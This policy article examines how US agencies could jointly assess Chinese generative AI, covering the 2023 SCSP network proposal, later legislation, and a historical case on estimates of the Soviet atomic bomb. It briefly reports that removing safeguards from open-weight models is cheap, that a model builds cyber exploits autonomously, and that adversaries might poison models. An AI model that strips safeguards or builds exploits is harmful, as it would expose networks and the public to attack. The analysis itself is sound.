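# Cross-agency expert networks for assessing foreign generative AI: structure and methods

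## What assessing foreign AI involves and who does it

A cross-agency expert network is a group of specialists who keep their posts in different government bodies but pool evidence and judgements on one subject. A 2023 proposal would create such a network in the United States for generative AI made abroad. Generative AI produces text, code, images or actions, and includes large language models and the agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks. American assessments concentrate on China because US intelligence agencies rank it as the most capable competitor in the field.

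An official who asks how good Chinese AI is may want to know what a model can do, what inputs its maker has, where people (including soldiers) are using it, or what the government behind it intends. The answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict the answers to the others. For example, an army can benefit a lot from a mediocre model, and a company with an excellent model can have too few chips to serve it to customers.

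### The four questions

Finding out what a model can do mostly means running it. Machine-learning engineers test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and they know how much a change in the set-up can alter the score. They are less able to judge whether attack code would get into a real network or whether a laboratory protocol would produce a working pathogen, so cyber and biology specialists have to review those outputs.

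The inputs are compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), data, talent and money. Evidence about them comes from company accounts, chip shipments, research papers and government budgets, but people without specialist knowledge misread the raw numbers. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in the year, but he also expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by wiring many chips together, which uses more electricity, and Chinese factories rely on older lithography machines that yield fewer usable chips. Estimating compute from these facts requires a chip specialist.

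Assessing AI funding requires an economist. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, by Chan's figures, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese firms also receive support that may not appear as their own spending. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, lists computing vouchers, state-backed laboratories and an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups.

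Evidence of deployment appears in procurement notices, download counts, surveys and company records. The Cipher Brief (2026), a national-security news site, cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese military's effort to modernise its health care. Linguists can find and read such evidence in Chinese. A military analyst then has to judge whether a hospital system affects how the military fights.

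Governments reveal their intent in published plans, and secret reporting may add to these. Chan reads China's 2017 AI plan and its later "AI Plus" initiative as aiming to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government services. According to RAND, the targets for 2030 are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. An economist can check whether funding matches the plan.

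The developer Zhipu shows why no single specialist can do this work. It appears under all four questions in a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with the House select committee on China in November. Two months earlier, an American AI company had reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The company rated it about level with Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months before. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's AI testing body, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The American company competes with Zhipu, so the government's finding carries more weight.

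A cyber specialist can establish that much by running the model, but the test doesn't show whether Zhipu could build the next one unaided. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs from American models. Chan accepts that such campaigns took place but doubts that they explain the progress, since distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. Determining how much a given developer copied requires a machine-learning engineer, probably with access to the American companies' account logs. The chip specialist then uses the answer to revise their estimate, because a laboratory that copies needs less compute.

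Zhipu is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and the committees devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. A military analyst would assess that material. An economist would assess how long leading Chinese developers can run heavy losses on state investment and subsidised compute. A linguist would have to judge whether phrases like "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" state policy or are an academic's interpretation of it. The committees quote that phrase from researchers at a Chinese state academy as evidence of a plan to make other countries dependent, and much of the judgement about intent depends on how it is read.

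### From raw reports to a finished assessment

The US intelligence community consists of 18 separate agencies, according to WYSO's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026), and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates their work. Collectors gather raw material by running human sources, intercepting messages or searching foreign publications. An all-source analyst combines every available kind of evidence, secret and public, into one judgement. The written version that goes to decision makers is called a finished assessment. A 2004 law requires the Director's office, ODNI, to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished assessments are timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources.

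When the agencies need a common judgement, the National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body inside ODNI, coordinates it. This depends on the agencies' willingness to take part, which has been inconsistent. In NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026), a Reuters story, two officials said that the CIA had stopped co-authoring NIC assessments, which left decision makers with fewer reports combining the agencies' views. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully". Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026) carried an updated version of the story, in which an official said that the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments in recent months.

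The rules for writing such judgements are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, which replaced a first version from 2007. An analyst who states a likelihood must draw on one of two sets of words, each tied to a range of probabilities:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
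| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Suppose an analyst expects a Chinese laboratory to match a certain American model within nine months. Writing "The laboratory will likely match it" commits the analyst to a probability between 55 and 80 percent. The analyst might then state low confidence in a second sentence, because nobody outside the laboratory has seen its unreleased work. A reader who saw both in one sentence could easily take "low confidence" to mean "improbable".

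The directive describes what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but does not define high, moderate or low confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies therefore use the levels inconsistently. This is a bigger problem for a network than for a single agency, because a chip analyst in one agency and a cyber analyst in another may mean different things by "moderate confidence".

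Analysts must fully consider significant differences in judgement, including those between two agencies, and tell the reader about them. A coordinated assessment should therefore not replace a disagreement with a compromise. Analysts must also separate assumptions from evidence, assess plausible alternative explanations, and name indicators that would change the judgement if they appeared. Where evidence is missing, they must work with collectors to get it. Each product must also explain how its main judgements differ from earlier ones, which is needed often in AI.

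### How AI differs from a missile programme

These habits developed around subjects such as foreign weapons, where a government owns the programme, keeps the design secret and builds up its stock over years. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), for example, projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will rise from more than 3,000 now to more than 16,000 by 2035. It gives no comparable figure for AI, and it is hard to see what there would be to count.

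RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology companies, with the state in a supporting role. Businesses, rather than government ministries, therefore hold much of the evidence. To learn how Chinese models were spreading in the United States, the House committees asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Even companies cannot always trace a model, because developers can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

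When a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, analysts can download the model that day and test it as often as they like, which missile analysts cannot do with a foreign missile. But this works only for models the developer chooses to release. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so the true gap with the United States "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". For models they cannot test, analysts still need secret collection and estimates from inputs, such as how much compute the developer could have used.

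Results also go out of date within months. The agencies' 2026 threat assessment used information up to 14 March. By September, according to the American company, an open-weight Chinese model was building exploits at the level of a model that had seemed exceptional in the spring. Annual assessments are too slow to track such changes, as are analysts who wait for a second and third source before revising.

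### The March 2026 threat assessment

In its short public assessment of Chinese AI, ODNI calls China "the most capable competitor" and says it aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, helped by its large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing international partnerships. The most advanced AI research depends on advanced chips, and China is speeding up its efforts to rely less on the United States for both chips and AI.

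All four questions get only thin answers. The AI pages name no Chinese company or model and don't estimate the size of the American lead. They describe AI's role in choosing targets in recent conflicts without tying it to the Chinese military. The sentences on China include no likelihood terms or confidence levels, so a reader cannot tell whether the 2030 aim rests on published plans, secret reporting or both. Some of this detail must have been left out because the pages are public, and the NIC offers policymakers more in a classified setting.

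In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) repeated the ranking to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence but left out the 2030 aim. She spent more time on AI in general, including how it will likely accelerate cyber threats. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the document with its predecessors and finds AI far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025. It also finds that the agencies warned about AI in disinformation and election interference in 2024 but said almost nothing about either in 2026.

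### Capability or adoption

The assessment includes a ranking of competitors and a remark about adoption, and analysts disagree about which deserves more attention. Some want to measure frontier capability, meaning what the most capable current models can do. Others think the spread of AI through industry and the armed forces matters more.

The House committees use cybersecurity to argue that capability matters. A dangerous skill can do damage before it spreads through an economy, because a single attacker can download a model and use it, and stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in compute. The committees therefore reject the assumption that Chinese models stay six months behind, at least for cyber. The case for capability is also economic. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an American strategy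 that relies on frontier AI soon bringing very large productivity gains. If it does, whoever has the best models will benefit first.

Chan argues for considering adoption because Chinese policymakers are competing in efficiency, adoption and robotics, which a capability ranking misses. He grants that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to artificial general intelligence mattered. CSIS lists others with similar views, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his co-author Selina Xu, who think that general intelligence has distracted American firms from nearer-term uses. The Cipher Brief applies the argument to the military, where a lead of a few months is nearly meaningless on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once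 models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to operational data and command systems.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. A bank's network defenders need to know about the best downloadable model the week it is released, but a new model's benchmark scores are little help to war planners, who need to know what military units have trained with.

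Adoption, however, is much harder to measure. CSIS compares three surveys. In one from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. In McKinsey's, from March 2025, the rates were nearly equal, at 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America. In Microsoft's, from November 2025, 26.3 percent of working-age people in the United States were using AI, against 15.4 percent in China, although China still had about 2.6 users for every American one. The surveys measure different things, and an American company that uses a Chinese model raises the American figure. Factory robots are easier to count, and China had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. But robot counts are a poor guide to the use of language models, and none of these figures covers armed forces. To assess adoption by the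 Chinese military, analysts have to rely on procurement notices and single cases such as DeepSeek's health-care work.

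## The 2023 proposal for a network of intelligence analysts

In September 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a bipartisan American non-profit whose leaders include Eric Schmidt, addressed a memo to the president and Congress titled *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Most of the memo is about how the intelligence agencies should use AI in their own work, from buying models to retraining analysts. The proposal for a network to assess other countries' AI takes up a single paragraph near the end.

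### What SCSP asked for

Under the proposal, the Director of National Intelligence would tell collectors to devote more resources to collecting information on foreign AI plans that are not public. The Director would also tell the National Intelligence Council to "assemble a network of IC [intelligence community] all-source analytic experts". These experts would assess how other countries, particularly China, develop and use large language models and other generative AI.

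SCSP thought collectors might need to work more closely with the analysts who understand AI to know what to look for. Suppose an analyst can't explain how a Chinese laboratory trained a strong model with the chips it is known to own. The analyst could ask collectors to find out whether the laboratory rents data centres abroad, which a collector without technical help might not think to check.

Analysts would also regularly evaluate foreign models for their usefulness in disinformation, weapons development, counterintelligence (finding and thwarting other countries' spies) and other harmful work. A case from elsewhere in the chapter illustrates what this would involve. A pro-Beijing influence operation called Spamouflage made videos in which AI-generated newsreaders presented a fictitious outlet, "Wolf News". The newsreaders fooled experts at first, but none of the videos drew more than 300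 views between November 2022 and February 2023, when researchers exposed them. The video tool alone would have suggested a serious threat and the view counts a trivial one, so a policymaker needed both findings, and a judgement about whether the operators were likely to find an audience later.

The NIC would also organise a separate red team with members from across the agencies. SCSP used "red team" in its older sense of a group that thinks through what an opponent would do, not in the AI companies' sense of people who attack their own company's model to find its weaknesses. The team would consider how China or another rival might block or undermine the US government's own use of language models. The chapter's one example is that a rival could "poison" a model with private data or protected intellectual property, which would keep the agencies from using it. The team would also consider how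 rivals might use AI to strengthen cyberattacks on American infrastructure and to aim more disinformation at Americans.

SCSP wanted the red team to present its findings to the White House and the congressional oversight committees by 1 January 2024. Although SCSP listed this work under "Longer-Term Efforts", the date fell two months before the deadline for a new directive on AI use, which it listed among the immediate actions. SCSP set no deadline for the network itself.

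SCSP's *Fact Sheet*, the short version of the memo, calls the network an "all-analysis expert network". This isn't a standard term and could include economists or engineers from outside the intelligence agencies, whereas the chapter restricts the network to all-source analysts within them. The difference is probably a slip from condensing the text, because the fact sheet also omits the regular evaluations and mentions the red team's findings without proposing a red team. The chapter is therefore the better guide to what SCSP wanted.

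### What the paragraph leaves open

The plan would have required little to start, since the Director can give the NIC a task without a new law and analysts in a network can stay at their own desks. But SCSP gave the network no budget, staff or named head, and left out nearly everything else needed to set it up, including how many members it should have. The chapter is much more specific about the agencies' own use of AI, for which SCSP wanted a senior official who reports to the Director and has authority over the agencies' AI budgets, and a committee with a list of tasks to finish in six months.

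The biggest gap in the proposal is its membership. All-source analysts mostly work from evidence that other people have gathered. If they relied on published scores, they would be limited to the tests the developer chose. If they ran the models themselves, they would need compute, engineers and specialists to review the output, and SCSP did not say where these would come from. It could not have named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside NIST, as the source, because the Commerce Department did not announce CAISI's predecessor until November 2023.

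In the chapter, SCSP argued that the agencies can't afford to "buy" external expertise and should train their own people, but it also suggested that technical specialists from private companies could volunteer for the National Intelligence Reserve Corps and form a "digital reserve force". SCSP never connected this force to the network, although it would have been an obvious source of people who build generative AI models. However, volunteers from an American AI company would have a conflict of interest when judging a Chinese competitor's model.

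The paragraph doesn't specify whether members would work full-time or part-time, and each arrangement has a drawback. Part-time members answer to managers who reward them for their home agency's work, so the network is likely to get only their leftover hours. Full-time members on loan can concentrate on the subject, but the host agency can lose them suddenly. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* describes this happening in June 2026, within days of Bill Pulte's arrival as acting Director. A small permanent core with a larger part-time membership would limit both problems, though the core would still need funding.

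The only guidance on how often members should report is the word "regularly". An annual paper would satisfy that but would be too slow for AI. It would make more sense for members to write a short evaluation in the days after a major open-weight release and a fuller estimate every few months.

SCSP did not discuss disagreement either. ODNI's rule on reporting differences covers the finished assessment. It doesn't cover how to handle a disagreement between a chip analyst and a cyber analyst over a draft, or whether the red team may contradict the network in front of Congress. The NIC would run both groups, so one senior official could smooth over a dispute before readers saw it.

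### What became of the idea

In April 2024, SCSP's *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) repeated the request for a network and a red team almost word for word, but dropped the regular evaluations and the deadline, which had passed. It updated other parts of the text. For example, the 2023 chapter had asked for a committee on AI use, and the 2024 paper reported that the agencies had organised a council of chief AI officers. It still said that the NIC "should" form the network, which suggests that SCSP, which had several former senior intelligence officials as advisers, did not know of an existing one. This is weak evidence, since the NIC could have formed a network in secret and the staff may have carried the old paragraph over.

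The proposal came closest to official adoption in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, the White House told the intelligence community, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to work together to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security.

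This list improves on SCSP's by including people who test models and people who make policy alongside the intelligence agencies. But the instruction names no lead, product or schedule. Agencies could comply by exchanging reports without agreeing on what the reports mean, which SCSP's network was intended to help them do.

The White House named no lead for the instruction on foreign frontier projects, though it named one for the instruction just before it. There it put the Defense Department in charge, in coordination with ODNI, of regularly comparing how far American, competitor and adversary national security establishments have adopted AI tools. It also gave CAISI the narrower jobs of evaluating Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and hosting meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare their methods of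 testing AI.

Congress has since taken up parts of SCSP's memo in two bills for fiscal 2027, though mostly the parts about the agencies' own use of AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate calendar in May 2026. The committee approved it by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. The bill would expand oversight of how the agencies use AI and set up a task force to watch for signs of Chinese military aggression toward Taiwan. The JNS summary includes no similar group for Chinese AI.

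The House committee passed its own version in a closed session on 20 July. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the bill has "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* lists the main provisions. The agencies would get much more money for access to frontier models, and a chief AI officer would coordinate strategy across them, much like the senior official SCSP wanted in 2023. The bill would also expand the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and write it into law. The provision closest to the proposed network would strengthen the sharing of information about AI threats, safety and security across the government. This could help analysts get evidence from other agencies, but information sharing alone doesn't require anyone to write a joint assessment.

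Neither bill is likely to become law on its own. The U.S. Congress enacted the previous year's intelligence bill as one division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate that act's successor, with very little time left before Democrats take over both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expects the defence policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", which would tie the intelligence provisions to a dispute over how much money the Pentagon should get. If the current Congress ends in January without a deal, the bills lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

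It is unclear whether the network or the red team ever existed. The Action Plan's instruction and the press summaries of the two bills mention neither. The red team could have briefed Congress privately, and a classified network could have operated for years without public notice.

### The NIC since 2025

Even if the NIC did form a network, it has since lost much of its ability to run one. *‘Little lily pads’: US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, The Straits Times' fuller version of the Reuters story, explains that the CIA's withdrawal from joint assessments did so much damage because the CIA had been the council's main author and the council relied heavily on its analysis of subjects such as Iran and Russia. After the CIA pulled back in 2025, its analysts continued to share intelligence and help with some reports but concentrated on their own assessments. Two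 people familiar with the matter said the NIC's output had slowed. An ODNI official disputed this and said production was close to "historic trendlines".

About 20 people have also left the NIC or lost their posts there, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on China, Russia and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. ODNI placed the official in charge of the council on administrative leave. ODNI as a whole shrank from about 2,000 employees in January 2025 to little more than half that number by July 2026. The damage to a network concerned mainly with Chinese AI is probably greater than one would infer from the overall figures, because the senior China officer would have been the natural person to settle arguments about what Beijing intends.

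Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some of the remaining analysts across the agencies avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House's views. They did not say which subjects this affects. If AI is one of them, better procedures for recording dissent won't help much, because analysts would leave dissent out of their first drafts.

There has been some recovery since Jay Clayton became Director in August. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that he has asked some of the staff who were let go to return. A US official told Reuters that Clayton, unlike his predecessor Tulsi Gabbard, recognises the council's value. The CIA's partial return to co-authorship is another sign of recovery, although the only source for it is one official.

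Clayton now has more reason than most Directors of National Intelligence to want a good assessment of foreign AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump made him White House AI czar and head of a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". According to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend government action. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. In November Clayton also became acting national cyber director. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* says he is working through the task force with the National Security Agency, the Treasury, Pentagon research officials and several White House offices. Together,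 these bodies have many of the specialists a network would need.

### Who should lead

The argument for the NIC is that testing covers only capability, while assessing inputs, deployment and intent requires a judgement coordinated across the agencies, which is the NIC's ordinary work. The council also has access to secret reporting on models China has not released, which a public test laboratory may never see, and it is not responsible for promoting the AI industry.

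The weakness of the National Intelligence Council (NIC) is that it can't make anyone take part. When the CIA stopped co-authoring, the NIC could not make it continue, and a network of volunteers from 18 agencies would be even more fragile. The NIC would also depend on other bodies for engineers and test equipment.

CAISI has the opposite strengths. Its staff can run a new open-weight model soon after release, and it publishes results, as it has for several Chinese models, so outsiders can criticise the method. But it can't direct intelligence collection. It also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so foreign governments may discount its findings about Chinese products. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center would avoid the first problem, since it combines technical staff with access to classified information. But the agency specialises in codes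 and intercepted communications, so a network run from there would probably be better at assessing cyber capability than Chinese industrial policy.

A new centre could have its own staff and budget, and a legal right to other agencies' data, but it would be hard to create. SCSP was not opposed to new bodies in principle, and the same chapter suggests an agency for open-source intelligence. Usher and colleagues found that change in the intelligence agencies has usually followed an intelligence failure, a foreign policy crisis, pressure from Congress or new leadership. The National Counterterrorism Center, for example, was created in response to the September 11 attacks. AI has not yet led to a failure of that kind, and many Republicans in Congress want ODNI to shrink. A new centre could also end up in disputes with other agencies over who is responsible for what. The Straits Times reports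 that in late 2025 the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the counterterrorism centre for several weeks because FBI leaders thought the centre had overstepped its authority.

It would probably be better for CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories to sign the test results and for the NIC to sign the judgement about what they mean. The engineers would have to be full members, present when the analysts draft. If they only supplied scores, nobody there could object when an analyst read too much into a small difference between two models. The NIC would need a senior China officer and a few permanent staff before it could do its part. Until then, CAISI could reasonably lead on capability alone and leave the other three questions to the agencies that already cover them.

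As Director, Clayton can task the collectors and the NIC, and as head of the task force he can bring in departments that a Director of National Intelligence does not control. But in September he publicly argued against a pause in AI development on the ground that other countries are continuing theirs. A finding that China had slowed down would weaken that argument, and his own office would have to publish it.

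## An interagency committee's estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb, 1946–1949

On 1 July 1949 a committee of six American agencies reported that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later. The committee had agreed on the wrong date even though it drew on physicists and engineers and reported every six months. SCSP's proposal left out both the technical staff and the timetable.

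### Members and evidence

The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee had members from the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem as an analyst, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the CIA held the chair. The CIA probably did most of the drafting too, since the July 1949 report was issued under the name of its Nuclear Energy Branch. A year earlier, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Director of Central Intelligence Hillenkoetter (1948) told President Truman that the CIA had prepared the estimate and that the other five agencies had examined it and concurred.

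The CIA's atomic analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of whom had done intelligence work for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). Their evidence came from several organisations. The US Army questioned a German physicist who had returned from a job interview in the Soviet Union. A British-run agent inside an East German chemical works supplied monthly shipping figures. CIA collectors obtained a railway document from the same works, and the Atomic Energy Commission had a laboratory in Iowa analyse samples of its product.

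The analysts could not share all of this information. The chemical company Union Carbide gave the CIA its production data for comparison, on condition that the CIA kept it from the Atomic Energy Commission, which sat on the committee and was one of the company's main customers. American law also prevented the analysts from discussing possible bomb yields with the British. In a cover note to the July 1949 report, Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that the two countries had agreed only on how much uranium the Soviets were mining and how much ore they had accumulated.

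### The sequence of estimates

The first estimate, from October 1946, took up one paragraph in a paper on Soviet weapons by the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA. The drafters warned that any projection ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork". Later papers narrowed the range:

| Date | Prepared by | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
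| 15 December 1947 | ORE | 1951 | No date given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA, with five agencies concurring | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | The committee | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the projections became more precise but less accurate. The actual date of the first Soviet bomb fell just outside the range estimated in 1946, but by 1948 the analysts considered the far end of that range most likely.

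In their history of how the Air Force detected the test, Northrup and Rock quote an early objection from a military intelligence director, who thought the December 1947 finding was too optimistic and likely to lull people into a false sense of security. He was complaining about its effect on readers, which gave the analysts no reason to re-examine their evidence.

### How the analysts reached their dates

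To make a plutonium bomb, a country has to produce uranium metal and irradiate it in a reactor, where a little of it turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium. The reactor usually needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so the chain reaction can continue. The practical choices in the 1940s were very pure graphite and heavy water.

Lowenhaupt describes how the analysts worked without being able to observe Soviet reactors. Engineering officers were used to calculating the minimum time a job would take and then judging how far it would slip. The scientists looked for bottlenecks, the scarce materials or difficult steps that would hold up everything else.

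The analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on American experience. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, 31 months before testing a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit". They later thought that the pilot reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947, which would move the earliest date to the first half or middle of 1950. Lowenhaupt confirms that this belief about the pilot reactor was crucial to the earliest date.

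American experience offered a surprisingly good timeline for the Soviet programme, at least for the earliest date, although Steury argues that it was not a valid one. The Soviet pilot reactor started on 25 December 1946, and 31 months from then is late July 1949, about a month before the test. The analysts were nearly right about the pace but used the wrong starting point. Once the reactor was running, the Soviets could work out more realistic purity requirements, which they sent to their East German supplier in February 1947. The analysts saw this sign that the reactor had started but attributed the change to a smaller experiment.

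The most probable date allowed for another three years of delay. Hillenkoetter gave Truman no calculation for the extra years, but Steury thinks they probably came from a belief that the Soviets were short of uranium and cut off from foreign equipment. The Americans and British had bought up most of the world's rich ore, some of it more than half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 percent. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys.

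Evidence against those figures had started to arrive in December 1946, when an engineer from the chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into metal. By January the Soviets were asking for 30 tons a month, distilled to a very high purity, which was enough for about 60 tons of uranium. American firms made three to five tons of calcium a year for uses outside the nuclear programme.

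In their June 1947 report, the analysts inferred from this that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But they estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in the ground, too little for a project of that size. The analysts trusted their ore estimate and concluded that the programme was "not proceeding well". They could equally have concluded that the estimate was too low, since the Soviets knew their own mines and would not order so much calcium without uranium to use it on. By 1946 the Soviets were in fact mining deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence. Lowenhaupt called the analysts' failure to consider this "hubris".

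In any case, uranium supply was a poor guide to when a country would build its first bomb, because it mainly limits how many reactors the country can run and how many bombs it can make. According to Lowenhaupt, two large American-type reactors needed about 200 tons of uranium to start and 500 tons a year after that. Even the 514 tons of oxide would have been enough to start one reactor.

In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. He therefore raised the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 to at most 50 if they completed the first in 1950, and at most 20 if they completed it in 1953. In the same memo he moved the earliest date for the first bomb from 1951 to mid-1950 and named mid-1953 as the most probable date, but he did not attribute either change to the uranium. By July 1949 the committee thought the Soviets had accumulated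 between 1,325 and 2,150 tons of uranium oxide, at least two and a half times the 1947 figure, but it still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

By then the analysts had found a second bottleneck, the supply of heavy water. Arneson's note reports "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make it. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, the shortage would keep them from producing enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Nobody had picked up even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite, but the committee did not rule it out. The committee also had evidence that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant that looked suited to extracting plutonium. It therefore kept mid-1950 as the earliest date.

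The first Soviet production reactor used graphite, as the Americans learned in 1956, and the Soviets had no heavy-water reactor running until 1951, not even for research. The committee therefore had good evidence about the slower route but none about the one the Soviets took. The lack of rumours about graphite meant little because so few rumours of any kind were getting out. The calcium was more informative, because graphite reactors tolerate fewer impurities than heavy-water reactors and the Soviet purity requirements were strict enough for graphite. But the Americans used the same pure uranium in both types and thought the Soviets might too, so the analysts drew no conclusion from the calcium.

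### The test and its detection

The Soviets exploded their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and kept it secret. The US Air Force found out because it had been flying aircraft with air filters over the North Pacific. According to Northrup and Rock, this detection network was operating two years before the earliest date anyone expected a Soviet test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for such a network in 1947. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that the Manhattan Project's former leaders, General Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, then thought the Soviets were still a decade from a bomb.

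On 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska. One of its filter papers, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, registered 85 radioactive counts per minute. The network had lowered its alarm threshold from 100 counts to 50 on 1 August, so the same reading in July would not have set off an alert. A second paper from the flight registered 153. All 111 previous alerts had had natural causes, and a chart from the previous day's intelligence briefing, still in the Washington analysis centre, gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test. The staff sent up more planes anyway. Within two weeks they had more than 500 radioactive samples, in which laboratories found the products of a recent nuclear explosion. That same month, a Defense Department panel recommended cutting the network's budget to a level $1.7 million below what the network had already committed.

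Word of the findings spread slowly through the government. On 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible explanation, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Ten days later George Kennan, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, told his colleagues about the explosion and set them to work on answers for the press, according to Savage's *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff*. On 20 September a panel of scientists including Oppenheimer confirmed the Air Force's analysis.

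That same day ORE issued a paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, sees this as a sign of how far ORE's analysts had drifted from scientific intelligence. Secrecy is probably also part of the explanation, since ORE's drafters would hardly have repeated the figure if anyone had told them what their director knew. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

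### Why the estimate was wrong

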